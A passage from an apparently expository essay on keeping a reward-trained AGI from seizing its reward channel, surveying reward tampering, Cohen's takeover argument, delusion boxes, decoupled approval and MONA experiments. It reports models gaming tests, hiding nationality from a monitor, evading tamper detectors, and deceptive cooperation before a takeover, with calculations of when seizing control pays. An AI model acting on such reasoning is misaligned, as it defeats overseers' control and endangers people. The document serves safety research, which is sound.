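The overseer could ask other people to judge the work too. If each judge wrongly accepts a bad design 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three accepts it about 10% of the time and a majority of five about 6%. But an AGI that learns from their verdicts will come to favour flaws that most of them miss, and once each judge is wrong more than half the time, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single judge. In the study by Wen and colleagues, raters accepted 65.1% of the models' wrong answers after the models had been trained on ratings of similar answers. A majority of three such raters, judging independently, would accept about 72%. Requiring all three to agree would cut this to about 28%, but if each rater accepted 80% of correct answers, the rule would also reject about half of the correct ones.

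Extra judges therefore help most when they have different weaknesses. ChatGPT had a huge number of users giving feedback, but enough of them liked agreement that agreeing still earned reward. It also helps if the AGI doesn't know who will judge its work. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. An overseer who works with the AGI every day lacks that protection, but could get some of it by sending finished work to strangers to judge.

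Delaying reward until the outcome is known protects the overseer from claims that events will disprove. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. They scored a purchase at −1 if the product lacked what the shopper needed, and at up to 1 if it was suitable and cheap. Buying nothing scored 0. When shoppers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, its ratings rose during training while the value of the purchases fell below zero. It learned, for example, to claim that a television had a resolution that none of the available models had. When shoppers learned how the purchase had turned out before giving their rating, ratings and value rose together. Some researchers favour rewarding approval given before the outcome is known for other reasons, but doing so gives up this protection.

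Waiting also lets persuasion wear off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. But those participants weren't talking to the AI every day, and an overseer who keeps talking to her AGI during the wait lets it renew the effect. She would do better to have the work judged by someone who has had no contact with the AGI since it finished. She could also cap the length and speed of its messages, but this would only reduce its persuasiveness to that of a coached champion debater, who still shifts opinions by nearly 10 points.

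A later verdict doesn't help if the AGI has changed what the overseer wants. In the mathematics behind the shopping experiment, the shopper's preferences are fixed, so learning the facts always brings her rating closer to her real interests. But if the AGI has taught the overseer to care more about an elegant design than a durable one, she will be sincerely pleased when she looks back after a year. The standards she wrote down before the project are a better safeguard against this than hindsight.

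AI assistants could check far more of the AGI's claims than the overseer can. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract factual claims from the conversations and check them against the web, and an overseer could do the same with the AGI's reports. This would address false claims that people miss, but it would not catch a misleading case built from carefully selected facts.

The AGI can also adapt to a checker. Williams and colleagues had a second language model remove conversations it considered harmful from the training data, which often reduced harmful behaviour. But the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to detect. The researchers also mixed in standard safety training data, sometimes as much as 75% of the total. In the therapy setting, this reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly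 but improved the model's scores on safety tests.

The overseer could keep some checks out of the reward and use them only to decide whether to stop the project, much as Byrnes would use honeypots to check whether training has worked. If she retrained the AGI until it passed these checks, they would become part of its training. OpenAI's expert testers were something like a separate check. They thought GPT-4o's behaviour was off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users who liked the model. An overseer would likewise have to choose whether to give more weight to a warning she can't quantify or to her own approval of the AGI's work.

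## Keeping the learner from taking over the reward channel

An AGI doesn't need its overseer's approval if it can get reward another way. It might press the button itself, rewrite the code that turns presses into reward, or threaten the overseer until she presses it. These are possible because every step between her judgement and the learner's update happens in the physical world, which a capable learner can act on.

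### Where the channel is open to attack

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) sort the possible attacks by whether the agent corrupts the reward function, its inputs, or the feedback used to train it.

An attack on the reward function changes its code or overwrites the number it produces. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run any code by making certain moves in the right order, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. With a reward button, the reward function may be a single line of code that adds 1 when a circuit closes, and an AGI that could edit this line could make it add a million.

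An attack on the inputs feeds the reward function false information without changing its code. In a hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The input to a button's reward function is the current in a wire, so joining two wires behind the wall is an attack on the input, and so is holding the button down with a robot arm. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has some reason not to fake the images from a camera it shares with its reward function, because it would blind itself too. A reward button doesn't offer this protection, because the AGI can send a false signal down the wire and still see.

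Attacks on the feedback matter when the reward function is learned from people. For example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update, with a reward function that always gives the maximum. A plain button has no learned reward function to corrupt. But some builders train a model on the overseer's past presses and let it supply the reward while she is away. The agent could then target the record of those presses.

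Everitt and colleagues use a small grid world to show how such an attack can earn an agent more reward. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the reward settings start out wrong and favour rocks. Walking over the user's square corrects the settings, and the agent can also flip them by standing on two other squares. The best plan for an ordinary reinforcement learner is to make rocks and diamonds both worth +1 and collect everything. Even avoiding the user's square counts as tampering here, because the designer was relying on the agent to accept correction. An AGI would be doing the same if it kept its overseer out of the server room when she came to fix a bug.

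An agent has a reason to tamper if it can and if tampering raises the reward it observes. Everitt and colleagues note an exception when the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every situation. An overseer who pressed the reward button constantly would remove the agent's incentive to rewrite the code, but also its incentive to work.

### The argument that an advanced agent would tamper

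Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to discover that it can take over its reward channel, and to do so. Their central claim is that an agent that learns its goal from observation can never distinguish the reward signal from what the signal is meant to indicate. If people send a large reward to indicate that the world is in a good state, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and no observation can refute this.

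Michael Cohen explains the argument with a magic box in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and it is never wrong. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as reward. The agent can explain its past rewards by supposing that reward equals the number on the box, which Cohen calls the *distal* model, or that reward equals the number the camera sees, the *proximal* model. Both predict exactly the same past, so the evidence leaves their relative odds unchanged:

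P(proximal | data) / P(distal | data) = P(proximal) / P(distal)

More data of the same kind won't show the agent whether the distal model is right, but the agent can test it by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees.

With a reward button, the overseer's satisfaction corresponds to the box, and the button corresponds to the camera. The AGI would run experiments that separate doing the work from the button being pressed. The overseer might run similar experiments to find out which of the two the AGI wants.

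The first of the six assumptions behind Cohen's conclusion is that the agent will form hypotheses about its surroundings, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. He imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game working out what earns points. The main dispute is over whether such an agent would *want* reward. *Reward is not the optimization target*, by Turner, argues that it would not. Cohen replies that an agent is unlikely to get far more reward than any human without trying to. This dispute matters less for Byrnes's visible button, because the builder is trying to make the AGI want presses.

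Cohen also assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of gaining information. He partly disputes this assumption, since he has designed an agent that violates it, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it unless someone makes a special effort to prevent it.

The third assumption is that the distal model doesn't start out vastly more plausible than the proximal one. Cohen thinks this assumption fails for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a theory with a planet Earth and a computer on it that rewards the program for positions the computer judges to be wins. For an AGI that already has to understand computers and cameras, the second theory adds little complexity. An interviewer suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that these rewards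 don't count. Cohen answered that this message needs its own signal, so the agent could adopt the theory that reward is whatever the camera sees unless that signal is on. Such tricks might make the proximal model more complicated, and he would like people to study whether they could make it complicated enough.

The fourth is that experiments are cheap. If p is the probability the agent gives to the proximal model, G is what it would gain from learning that this model is right, and c is the cost of the test, the test is worthwhile when

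p · G > c

If a test loses the agent one press but could gain it 9,000, the agent will run the test whenever p is above about 0.011%. An agent that cares only about the next few presses, and could gain at most 5, will run it only if p is above 20%. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't behave as he describes.

The remaining two assumptions are that an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably find some way to take control, and that a more advanced agent is likely to beat a less advanced one in any contest it can win. An interviewer objected that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that it is hard, but thought an agent much cleverer than its opponents could probably do it.

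In Cohen's account, the agent wouldn't stop once it controlled the camera. If it could raise its chance of maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, it would do so, for example by building defences against comets. At one press a day, and without discounting, that improvement is worth about 330 presses. If the agent discounts each day by a factor of 0.999, the improvement is worth only about 0.0009 of a press. But an agent that only maximizes reward would still pursue it if using energy doesn't reduce its reward. People need some of the same energy to grow food, so they would be competing with the agent for it, and Cohen warns that losing would be bad.

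### The same worry about AIXI and the delusion box

Hutter had raised a version of this worry years before. His AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents as perhaps the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, AIXI considers every computable environment it could be in and chooses actions that lead to high expected reward across all of them. It treats each environment as a program q and gives shorter programs more weight:

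weight of q = 2^(−length of q in bits)

AIXI is incomputable, so no real computer can run it, but its weights show what Cohen's third assumption requires. If the shortest proximal model is 13 bits longer than the shortest distal one, it starts with odds of 1 to 8,192, which is still enough to justify the one-press test above. At 14 bits the odds fall to 1 to 16,384, and the agent leaves the camera alone. Fourteen bits is not much extra description for an AGI that already knows what a wire is, though the gap between the two models would be enormous for the chess program.

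Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) credits a 2005 book by Hutter with the concern that AIXI might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter doubted that AIXI would hack its own reward system. Yudkowsky thought it would. According to *Delusion Box*, a short reference article, he argued that AIXI could find ways to control its reward channel and would then stop doing what its users were trying to train it to do.

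Ring and Orseau treated this more formally in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined a "delusion box" that an agent can place between itself and the world. If the world sends observation oₑ, the agent receives d(oₑ), where d is any function the agent chooses. The agent can therefore give itself a reward of 1 at every step, while honest work yields less than 1 on average. They argued that agents seeking reward, a fixed goal or correct predictions would all use the box, but that an agent seeking knowledge wouldn't do so consistently, because the box cuts it off from anything new. When they also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program, the reward-seeking agent behaved, under reasonable conditions, like one whose only task was to survive.

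Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that these arguments, though written formally, aren't complete proofs. *AIXIjs* (2017) accompanies software demonstrations of AIXI-like agents, including one of wireheading, which the paper calls almost by definition the most rational thing for a reward maximiser to do. Its author built the demonstration to illustrate that point, so it adds little evidence. All these agents aim directly at their reward or observations, whereas Byrnes's AGI uses a learned value function and may care about the button press rather than the reward signal. That difference would affect which part of the channel the AGI attacked, but it would want control either way.

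### When taking the button pays

An AGI that wants control still has to decide whether to risk an attempt. Suppose cooperation earns it one press a day, and each day of delay multiplies the value of a press by 0.999. Cooperating forever is then worth

1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.999) = 1,000

If control of the button would bring 100 presses a day, success is worth 100,000. Suppose failure is worth nothing, because the overseer shuts the AGI down for good. If s is its chance of success, an attempt pays when

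s · 100,000 > 1,000

or when s is above 1%. The overseer could instead cap the reward at one press a day, so that the reward function ignores any further presses. Success is now worth only 1,000. If the AGI already earns 0.9 presses a day on average by cooperating, it would be giving up 900, and s has to be above 90%.

The discount factor affects both sides equally and drops out. If cooperation earns c a day, control earns k, and a failed attempt leaves the AGI with f, an attempt pays when

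s > (c − f) / (k − f)

| Daily reward from cooperation | From control | After failure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | Any |

The cap is much weaker if the overseer has high standards and presses the button on only half of all days. It is also much weaker if she forgives failed attempts. In the last row, she puts the AGI straight back to work after a failed attempt, or never notices it, so the AGI may as well keep trying. At a 5% chance each time, 14 unnoticed attempts would give it a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

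If the AGI had to go without presses for more than 105 days to carry out its plan, then under the cap even certain success wouldn't be worth it. But it can keep earning presses by working normally while it prepares. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI expecting far more reward after a takeover might pursue ordinary reward beforehand only as a deceptive tactic, to avoid suspicion. Byrnes similarly predicts in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the AI will cooperate for as long as that serves its own interest and turn on people as soon as it doesn't. In that case, an overseer who saw years of good work couldn't tell from the work alone how close the AGI was to its threshold.

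### What caps, locks and divided control buy

Capping the reward raised the threshold from 1% to 90%, but a cap removes only the prospect of more presses, and the AGI can still want to make future presses more secure. Suppose that on any given day there is a 0.1% chance that people will end the project for good. Cooperation is then worth only about 450, and if control would remove that risk, the threshold falls from 90% to 45%. For the same reason, the comet defences in Cohen's argument don't depend on the agent wanting unlimited reward; his magic box never shows a number above 1.

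The cap is also part of the channel it protects, so an AGI that gains access to the reward function can delete the cap. And as with Bostrom's reward tokens, the builder can't be sure that a learned value function will reflect a limit the AGI has never reached.

Physical security acts on the other side of the inequality by lowering s. The overseer can lock up the button, run the wire through a tamper-proof pipe, and put the computer in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. When an interviewer proposed measures like these, Cohen replied that his argument already assumes tampering is so hard that the agent would have to take over the world to do it safely, because people would notice and switch it off if it merely hacked its own memory.

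A more thorough kind of isolation changes what the learner believes it can achieve. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) describe a variant of AIXI that eventually learns that nothing it does to the outside world will affect its reward, so it has no incentive to gain power there. They show that it comes to earn reward at least as well as a human mentor while relying on the mentor less and less. The result needs a formal assumption that they could only probe by experiment, and like AIXI, the agent is a theoretical construction. It would also be of limited use to someone who wants a billion dollars, because it would have no reason to earn money in the outside world.

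The benefit of Byrnes's idea of splitting control among several people depends on the AGI's ability. Suppose three of five keyholders must agree before a press counts, and the AGI has the same independent chance of winning over or robbing each of them.

| AGI's chance against one keyholder | Chance of getting three of five |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 94% |

With the uncapped button and its 1% threshold, an AGI with a 10% chance of succeeding against each keyholder would attack a single keyholder but not a group of five. At 20%, it would attack the group too. Above 50%, dividing control makes things worse. Under the capped scheme, a single keyholder would be safe until the AGI's chance reached 90%, but the group would be safe only until its chance against each member reached about 75%. Requiring all five to agree would fix this, but if each is unavailable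 one day in ten, an honest AGI would receive no reward on 41% of days. These figures also make the group look safer than it is, because an argument that persuades one keyholder will often persuade the rest, and an AGI that can write to its own memory doesn't need the keyholders at all.

Some of the keyholders could be AIs. Cohen expects an AI guard that wants reward to be a poor one, because a cleverer AI could offer it maximal reward forever for keeping quiet, and it would have no reason to refuse. An interviewer then suggested giving one AI the goal of thwarting the other. Cohen thinks this would be unstable, and compares it to two people throwing basketballs at the same hoop from opposite sides and relying on the balls to collide every time. A participant in an older online discussion was less worried, and thought that enough weaker AIs guarding resources could make a takeover so difficult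 and risky that the AI wouldn't bother. This claim about s could well be true for some time.

But the threshold stays fixed while s rises with the AGI's ability. Suppose an AGI starts with a 0.1% chance of success, and each new version doubles its odds. The fourth upgrade takes it past 1%, and the fourteenth past 90%, so the cap has delayed the problem by ten upgrades. Better locks would delay it by a few more, but the people who sell the AGI's work have a strong incentive to keep upgrading it. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They look instead for training rules that give the agent no reason to tamper. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes describes his own suggestions for securing the button as ways of delaying the inevitable.

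It is less clear whether there would be any warning. Cohen doubts that weaker agents would cause the same trouble, since an agent that can't take over the reward channel does badly by trying. But this assumes that the agent estimates its chances accurately, and an overconfident AGI might try too early and reveal its goal.

### After a successful takeover

Byrnes finds it hard to say what the AGI would do if it did get power. It might force people to press the button over and over, or drug or brainwash them into wanting to. It might be content with a robot that pressed the button, or it might build more buttons and wire each one to itself. He thinks it would probably want to kill most or all humans if it could, because people who remained free could destroy its buttons. Or it might "domesticate" humans into a species that looks much like us and loves pressing buttons. He considers astronomical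 amounts of suffering very unlikely on this path, though the people it kept to press buttons might not have pleasant lives.

Cohen's agent would be dangerous even to people who didn't want to interfere, because it would want their energy for its fortress. The participant who trusted weaker AIs suggested, more mildly, that the AI could put the button on a spaceship and leave, since nobody would seriously pursue it. This might be the safer choice for an AI that could escape but couldn't be sure of winning a war. An AI that was sure of winning would have less reason to leave, because it would be giving up a planet's worth of resources and leaving behind people who could build a rival.

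Byrnes is uncertain because the AGI's values adjust to the reward function only after it has acted. A takeover puts it in situations that its training never covered, where a learned function's behavior is always hard to predict. Suppose the AGI has come to credit half the value of a press to the sight of a human hand and half to the button going down. Before it has tried a robot, it values a robot's press at 0.5 and a person's at 1, so it would choose the robot only if the robot could press more than twice as often. The first robot press brings the full reward of 1, which, with a learning rate of 0.5, raises the value of the next to 0.75 and gives the AGI less reason to keep people around. If it had credited only the hand, it would have valued a robot's press at 0 and might never have tried one.

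Experience would correct many such errors, but some of the AGI's choices, such as rewriting its own code, would be irreversible. It might also avoid experiences that would change its values. Everyone else's future could therefore depend on how the AGI happened, years earlier, to assign credit for the first few button presses.

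## Changing the training rule so that tampering does not pay

Locks, caps and extra keyholders make it harder or less rewarding for an AGI to take over its reward channel, but they don't remove its incentive to try. Some researchers have looked for training rules under which a learner gains nothing by tampering, even when tampering is easy. If such a rule worked, the overseer wouldn't have to keep improving the locks as the AGI became more capable.

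### Judging plans by the present reward function

An ordinary reinforcement learner tries to collect as much reward as it can, whatever the reward function happens to be when the reward arrives. Everitt and colleagues analyse an alternative called *current-reward-function optimisation*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code. The agent imagines the situations that each plan would lead to and scores all of them with the reward function it has now:

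- ordinary learner: maximise the sum of R_t(s_t) over future times t
- changed learner: maximise the sum of R_k(s_t) over future times t

Here s_t and R_t are the situation and the reward function at time t, and k is the present time. Suppose the present function gives 1 for fetching a diamond, and the agent could rewrite it to give a million for standing still. An ordinary learner compares 1 with a million and rewrites the function. A learner trained with the changed rule uses its present function to evaluate standing still, gets 0, and fetches the diamond.

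However, the agent's later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then. If the agent takes this into account, it will want to protect its present function, because a later version of itself with different goals might undo its work. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, where the initial settings wrongly favour rocks, such an agent avoids the user who would correct it and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues get the intended behaviour only from an agent that plans as if it will always pursue its present goal, even if its reward function changes. This agent has no reason to seek or avoid correction, so it passes the user, gets corrected and gathers diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents.

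The argument assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues base their conclusions on causal diagrams and the grid world example. They haven't trained agents this way, and they call practical algorithms and tests an important next step.

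An agent that leaves its reward function alone could still feed it false information. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the rule with a proposal by Bill Hibbard, in which the reward function takes the agent's beliefs about the world as input instead of its camera images. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond over its lens still believes there is no diamond there, so it gets no reward. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly.

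The rule does little to prevent tampering with a plain reward button. The present reward function is "add 1 when the circuit closes", which scores a plan to join the wires as highly as a plan to earn a press. The builder wants plans judged by the overseer's own standards, but the program has no copy of those standards to apply to imagined futures. The builder would first have to train a model of the overseer's judgement, and the agent would then look for plans that the model scores too highly.

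### Rating an action the learner did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, change which action the overseer rates. Her rating, or approval, is meant to take an action's long-term consequences into account, so the learner only has to maximise the next rating, as TAMER does. At each moment, the learner picks two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one of them, a, and asks the overseer about the other, k. It then applies this rule:

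θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s)

Here d is the rating that reaches the learner, which may differ from the one the overseer gave. The rule has the same form as COACH's, because ∇ log π equals ∇π / π, but it reinforces the action the overseer was asked about instead of the action the learner took.

Suppose a learner can either work, which the overseer rates at 1, or move the scoreboard, which she rates at 0. Moving the scoreboard adds 10 to the next rating. The learner currently does each half the time.

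| Action the overseer rates | Average rating for working | Average rating for moving the scoreboard |
|---|---|---|
| The one the learner took | 1 | 10 |
| One picked independently | 6 | 5 |

With independent picks, the learner moves the scoreboard half the time, whichever action she is rating. This raises both averages by 5, so working stays ahead by 1.

The same holds for any corruption c that is added to every rating alike. If δ is the overseer's true rating and E stands for an average, the average update, leaving out α, is

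E[(δ + c) · ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

Because the learner picks a and k independently, the corruption appears in a separate term. The last factor is always 0 because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so any increase in some is offset by decreases in others. On average, the learner therefore changes exactly as it would have without tampering.

To test this, the researchers used REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). In most simulations, reward reaches the learner through code that it can't touch. In REALab, the distance between two blocks represents the reward, and the learner can push or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts every later reading.

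The learner had to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 and a large one was worth 10. The large apple was behind a door that opened when the learner stood on a sensor. Taking it ended the episode, so the best plan was to gather the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback read from the blocks was ever off by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
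|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The learner in the last row received its reward directly and had no reason to move the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate presumably comes from bumping into them. Decoupled approval matched that rate. A second version of decoupled approval, based on a different learning algorithm, did less well, lowering tampering from 26% to 12%.

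Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from approval with a one-step horizon, before any decoupling. Learners trained this way didn't seek out the blocks, but they moved them when the blocks lay on the way to the apples. Uesato and colleagues warn against expecting the same improvement in other settings, because how much a short horizon helps depends on the task. A single action could include a whole act of tampering if it is an instruction that sets off a long series of smaller steps.

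If a check is built into the reward, the learner can find ways to evade it, as happened with the tampering detector. The detector caught every tampering episode by an ordinary learner that it hadn't been trained on. But a learner penalised by the detector moved the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The experiment made the overseer's job easier than it would be in reality. The ratings came from a network that had already learned the task with secure reward, and training took roughly 100 million steps. A person would have to rate many actions without ever seeing their results.

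The mathematical result also requires tampering to raise all ratings equally, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. An AGI might persuade its overseer that moving the scoreboard is a good idea, which would raise her rating of that action only. Suppose that, in the example, moving the scoreboard adds 10 only to ratings of moving it. If the learner moves it with probability p, the average rating is 10p for moving it and 1 for working, so the rule trains the learner to tamper if p is above 10% but still trains it to work if p is lower. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can work in such cases when the learner rarely tries the harmful action.

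### Replacing the outcome with a forecast

Decoupled approval builds on *approval-directed agents*, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. For each action it could take, such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate the action if she considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest estimate, rather than pursuing a goal of its own. As Byrnes explains in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, the hope was that such an AGI wouldn't lie to its supervisors, because they wouldn't want it to, though he adds that this sounds much simpler than it is.

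Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, took up a version of Christiano's idea under the name "process-based supervision". In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes says its essential parts include cutting the AI off from the outside world while it thinks and not expecting the method to solve safety completely. Byrnes now treats process-based supervision as the same idea as MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) present in *MONA*.

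An ordinary learner chooses actions for their immediate reward plus all the reward that follows. MONA replaces the later reward with the overseer's forecast:

- ordinary learner: maximise r(s, a) + expected later reward
- MONA: maximise r(s, a) + F(s, a)

Here F(s, a) is her estimate of how much action a will help with the rest of the task. She makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

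Suppose an AGI can ask for a key to the server room today and use it next week to press its own reward button 100 times. The overseer, who suspects nothing, rates the request at 0.4 and a routine experiment at 0.6. If an ordinary learner ever tries the plan, it learns to value the request highly because the request led to 100 presses. Under MONA, those presses don't affect the value of the request, so the AGI learns to run the experiment. This works even if the overseer doesn't detect the plan, as long as she sees no particular merit in handing over the key.

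MONA protects only against schemes that take more than one step. It still rewards a single action that gets a higher rating than it deserves, such as flattery, so the AGI has a reason to mislead the overseer about the action she is rating.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings, using the same rewards for MONA and for ordinary reinforcement learning. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A judge model scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA used Python's built-in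 sorting function. It earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave it room to improve, and they think this affected the training in subtle ways.

The second setting was about loans. The model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had invented the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most

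0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · (−1) = 0.4

MONA reached about this level. Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it because the model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. The monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the score of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed.

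It is less clear that the monitor taught the model to be secretive. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third setting was a small grid world with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The learner earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The episode was supposed to end after one box, but it ended only if the camera detected the box going in. By blocking the camera with one box, the learner could earn the reward for both. This paid off even if it took 20 extra steps, which reduced its reward by only 0.2. With good forecasts and a one-step horizon, the learner pushed in one box and stopped. As the researchers lengthened its horizon, it blocked the camera more often. Noisier forecasts made the learner worse at the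 task, but an intermediate horizon could still give good performance without cheating. MONA also stopped the cheating in learners that always cheated at the start.

MONA fails if outcomes influence the forecast. In the loan setting, the researchers tried having a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and used the result in place of the judge's score. The model soon learned to hide nationality in its summaries again, this time for the copy to pick up.

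This conflicts with the lesson of Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, in which waiting for the outcome protected shoppers from false claims. Farquhar and colleagues reply that waiting helps against sycophancy, which needs only one step, but rewards schemes that take several steps. For future superhuman systems, they think it safer to use forecasts and deal with sycophancy by other means. An overseer who can measure a solar cell herself, and whose AGI can't yet interfere with the measurement, may reasonably prefer to wait for the result.

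### What the learner loses

Byrnes objects that a learner limited to steps its overseer can foresee loses much of what would make an AGI useful. Silver and Sutton make the same complaint about "prejudgement", and Farquhar and colleagues largely concede the point. They cite a move that DeepMind's AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder, and people understood how good it was only after the game. An agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty finding that move, because no overseer would have rated it highly beforehand. Likewise, an AGI designing solar cells might succeed with a material its overseer thought hopeless, but under MONA it would not learn from that success to value the steps that led there. Byrnes's billion-dollar offer instead pays for the result and leaves the method to the AGI.

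Farquhar and colleagues answer that this loss may be worth accepting. A strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant, or it may exploit a flaw in the reward, and the overseer often can't tell which. In Go, though, the reward is exactly right, so a surprising winning move is a good move. They don't recommend MONA for present systems, because developers can still detect and correct most cheating before it does serious harm. They expect it to become worthwhile once AI systems can cheat in ways that people can't detect.

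The loss may also be smaller than it seems, because judging a step is usually easier than thinking of it. Filan (2025), interviewing MONA's co-developer David Lindner, asks whether the method could produce AI smarter than humans. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it can at least improve on an expert. If each forecast equals the reward the expert would collect by taking over after that step, the learner does at least as well as the expert from every situation. For example, an expert may overlook the best of five experiments when planning alone, but rate all five correctly when shown them. The learner will then choose the best one at every step, and these gains add up over a long project.

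Better overseers could reduce the loss further. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could hand the forecasting to a research team, or to a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. The AGI could then use any strategy that these forecasters understood. But they warn that in the loan setting, traders might spot the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then pass on their prediction as approval and reward the cheating without knowing it.

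She also has to decide how much work to rate at once. If she rates a month's work as one step, the AGI could carry out an entire scheme within it. But splitting a project into 1,000 steps and spending ten minutes rating each would take her about 167 hours. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest steps that the overseer can judge accurately, but admit that strongly superhuman AI might require very short ones. They leave to future work the question of which kinds of forecast best balance safety and creativity in a realistic setting.

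### Whether the rules suit a brain-like learner

All three proposals are harder to apply to the brain-like AGI that Byrnes has in mind. Decoupled approval and MONA make a learner short-sighted by changing how reward trains it. But a brain-like AGI would also plan with a world model, and a short-sighted learning rule doesn't shorten its plans.

In the earlier example of the task, the press and the reward, a discount factor of 0 means that no value passes back from the press to the task, so the task's value stays at 0. But the press's value still rises, because the press comes immediately before the reward. An AGI that understands the world can then work out a month-long plan that leads to a press, whether by honest work or by theft. To prevent this, the builder would have to limit how far ahead the AGI can plan, but long plans are a large part of what she wants from it.

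Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes only an incentive that comes from reinforcement learning. A model that got its goals another way might still scheme over many steps. One reader of *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* noted that supervising an AI's proposed plans may work very differently depending on where its abilities come from. A brain-like AGI would owe far more of its competence to reinforcement than a language model does, so it would lose more if later outcomes never trained it.

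Decoupled approval has a similar difficulty with continual learning. The overseer could rate plans that the AGI has imagined but not carried out, which suits a planner. But the AGI's values would also change in response to the reward it received while acting. If it tampered with the scoreboard and then got a high score, ordinary credit assignment would favour tampering again. To prevent this, the builder would have to update the AGI's values only from ratings of imagined plans, not from anything it actually did.

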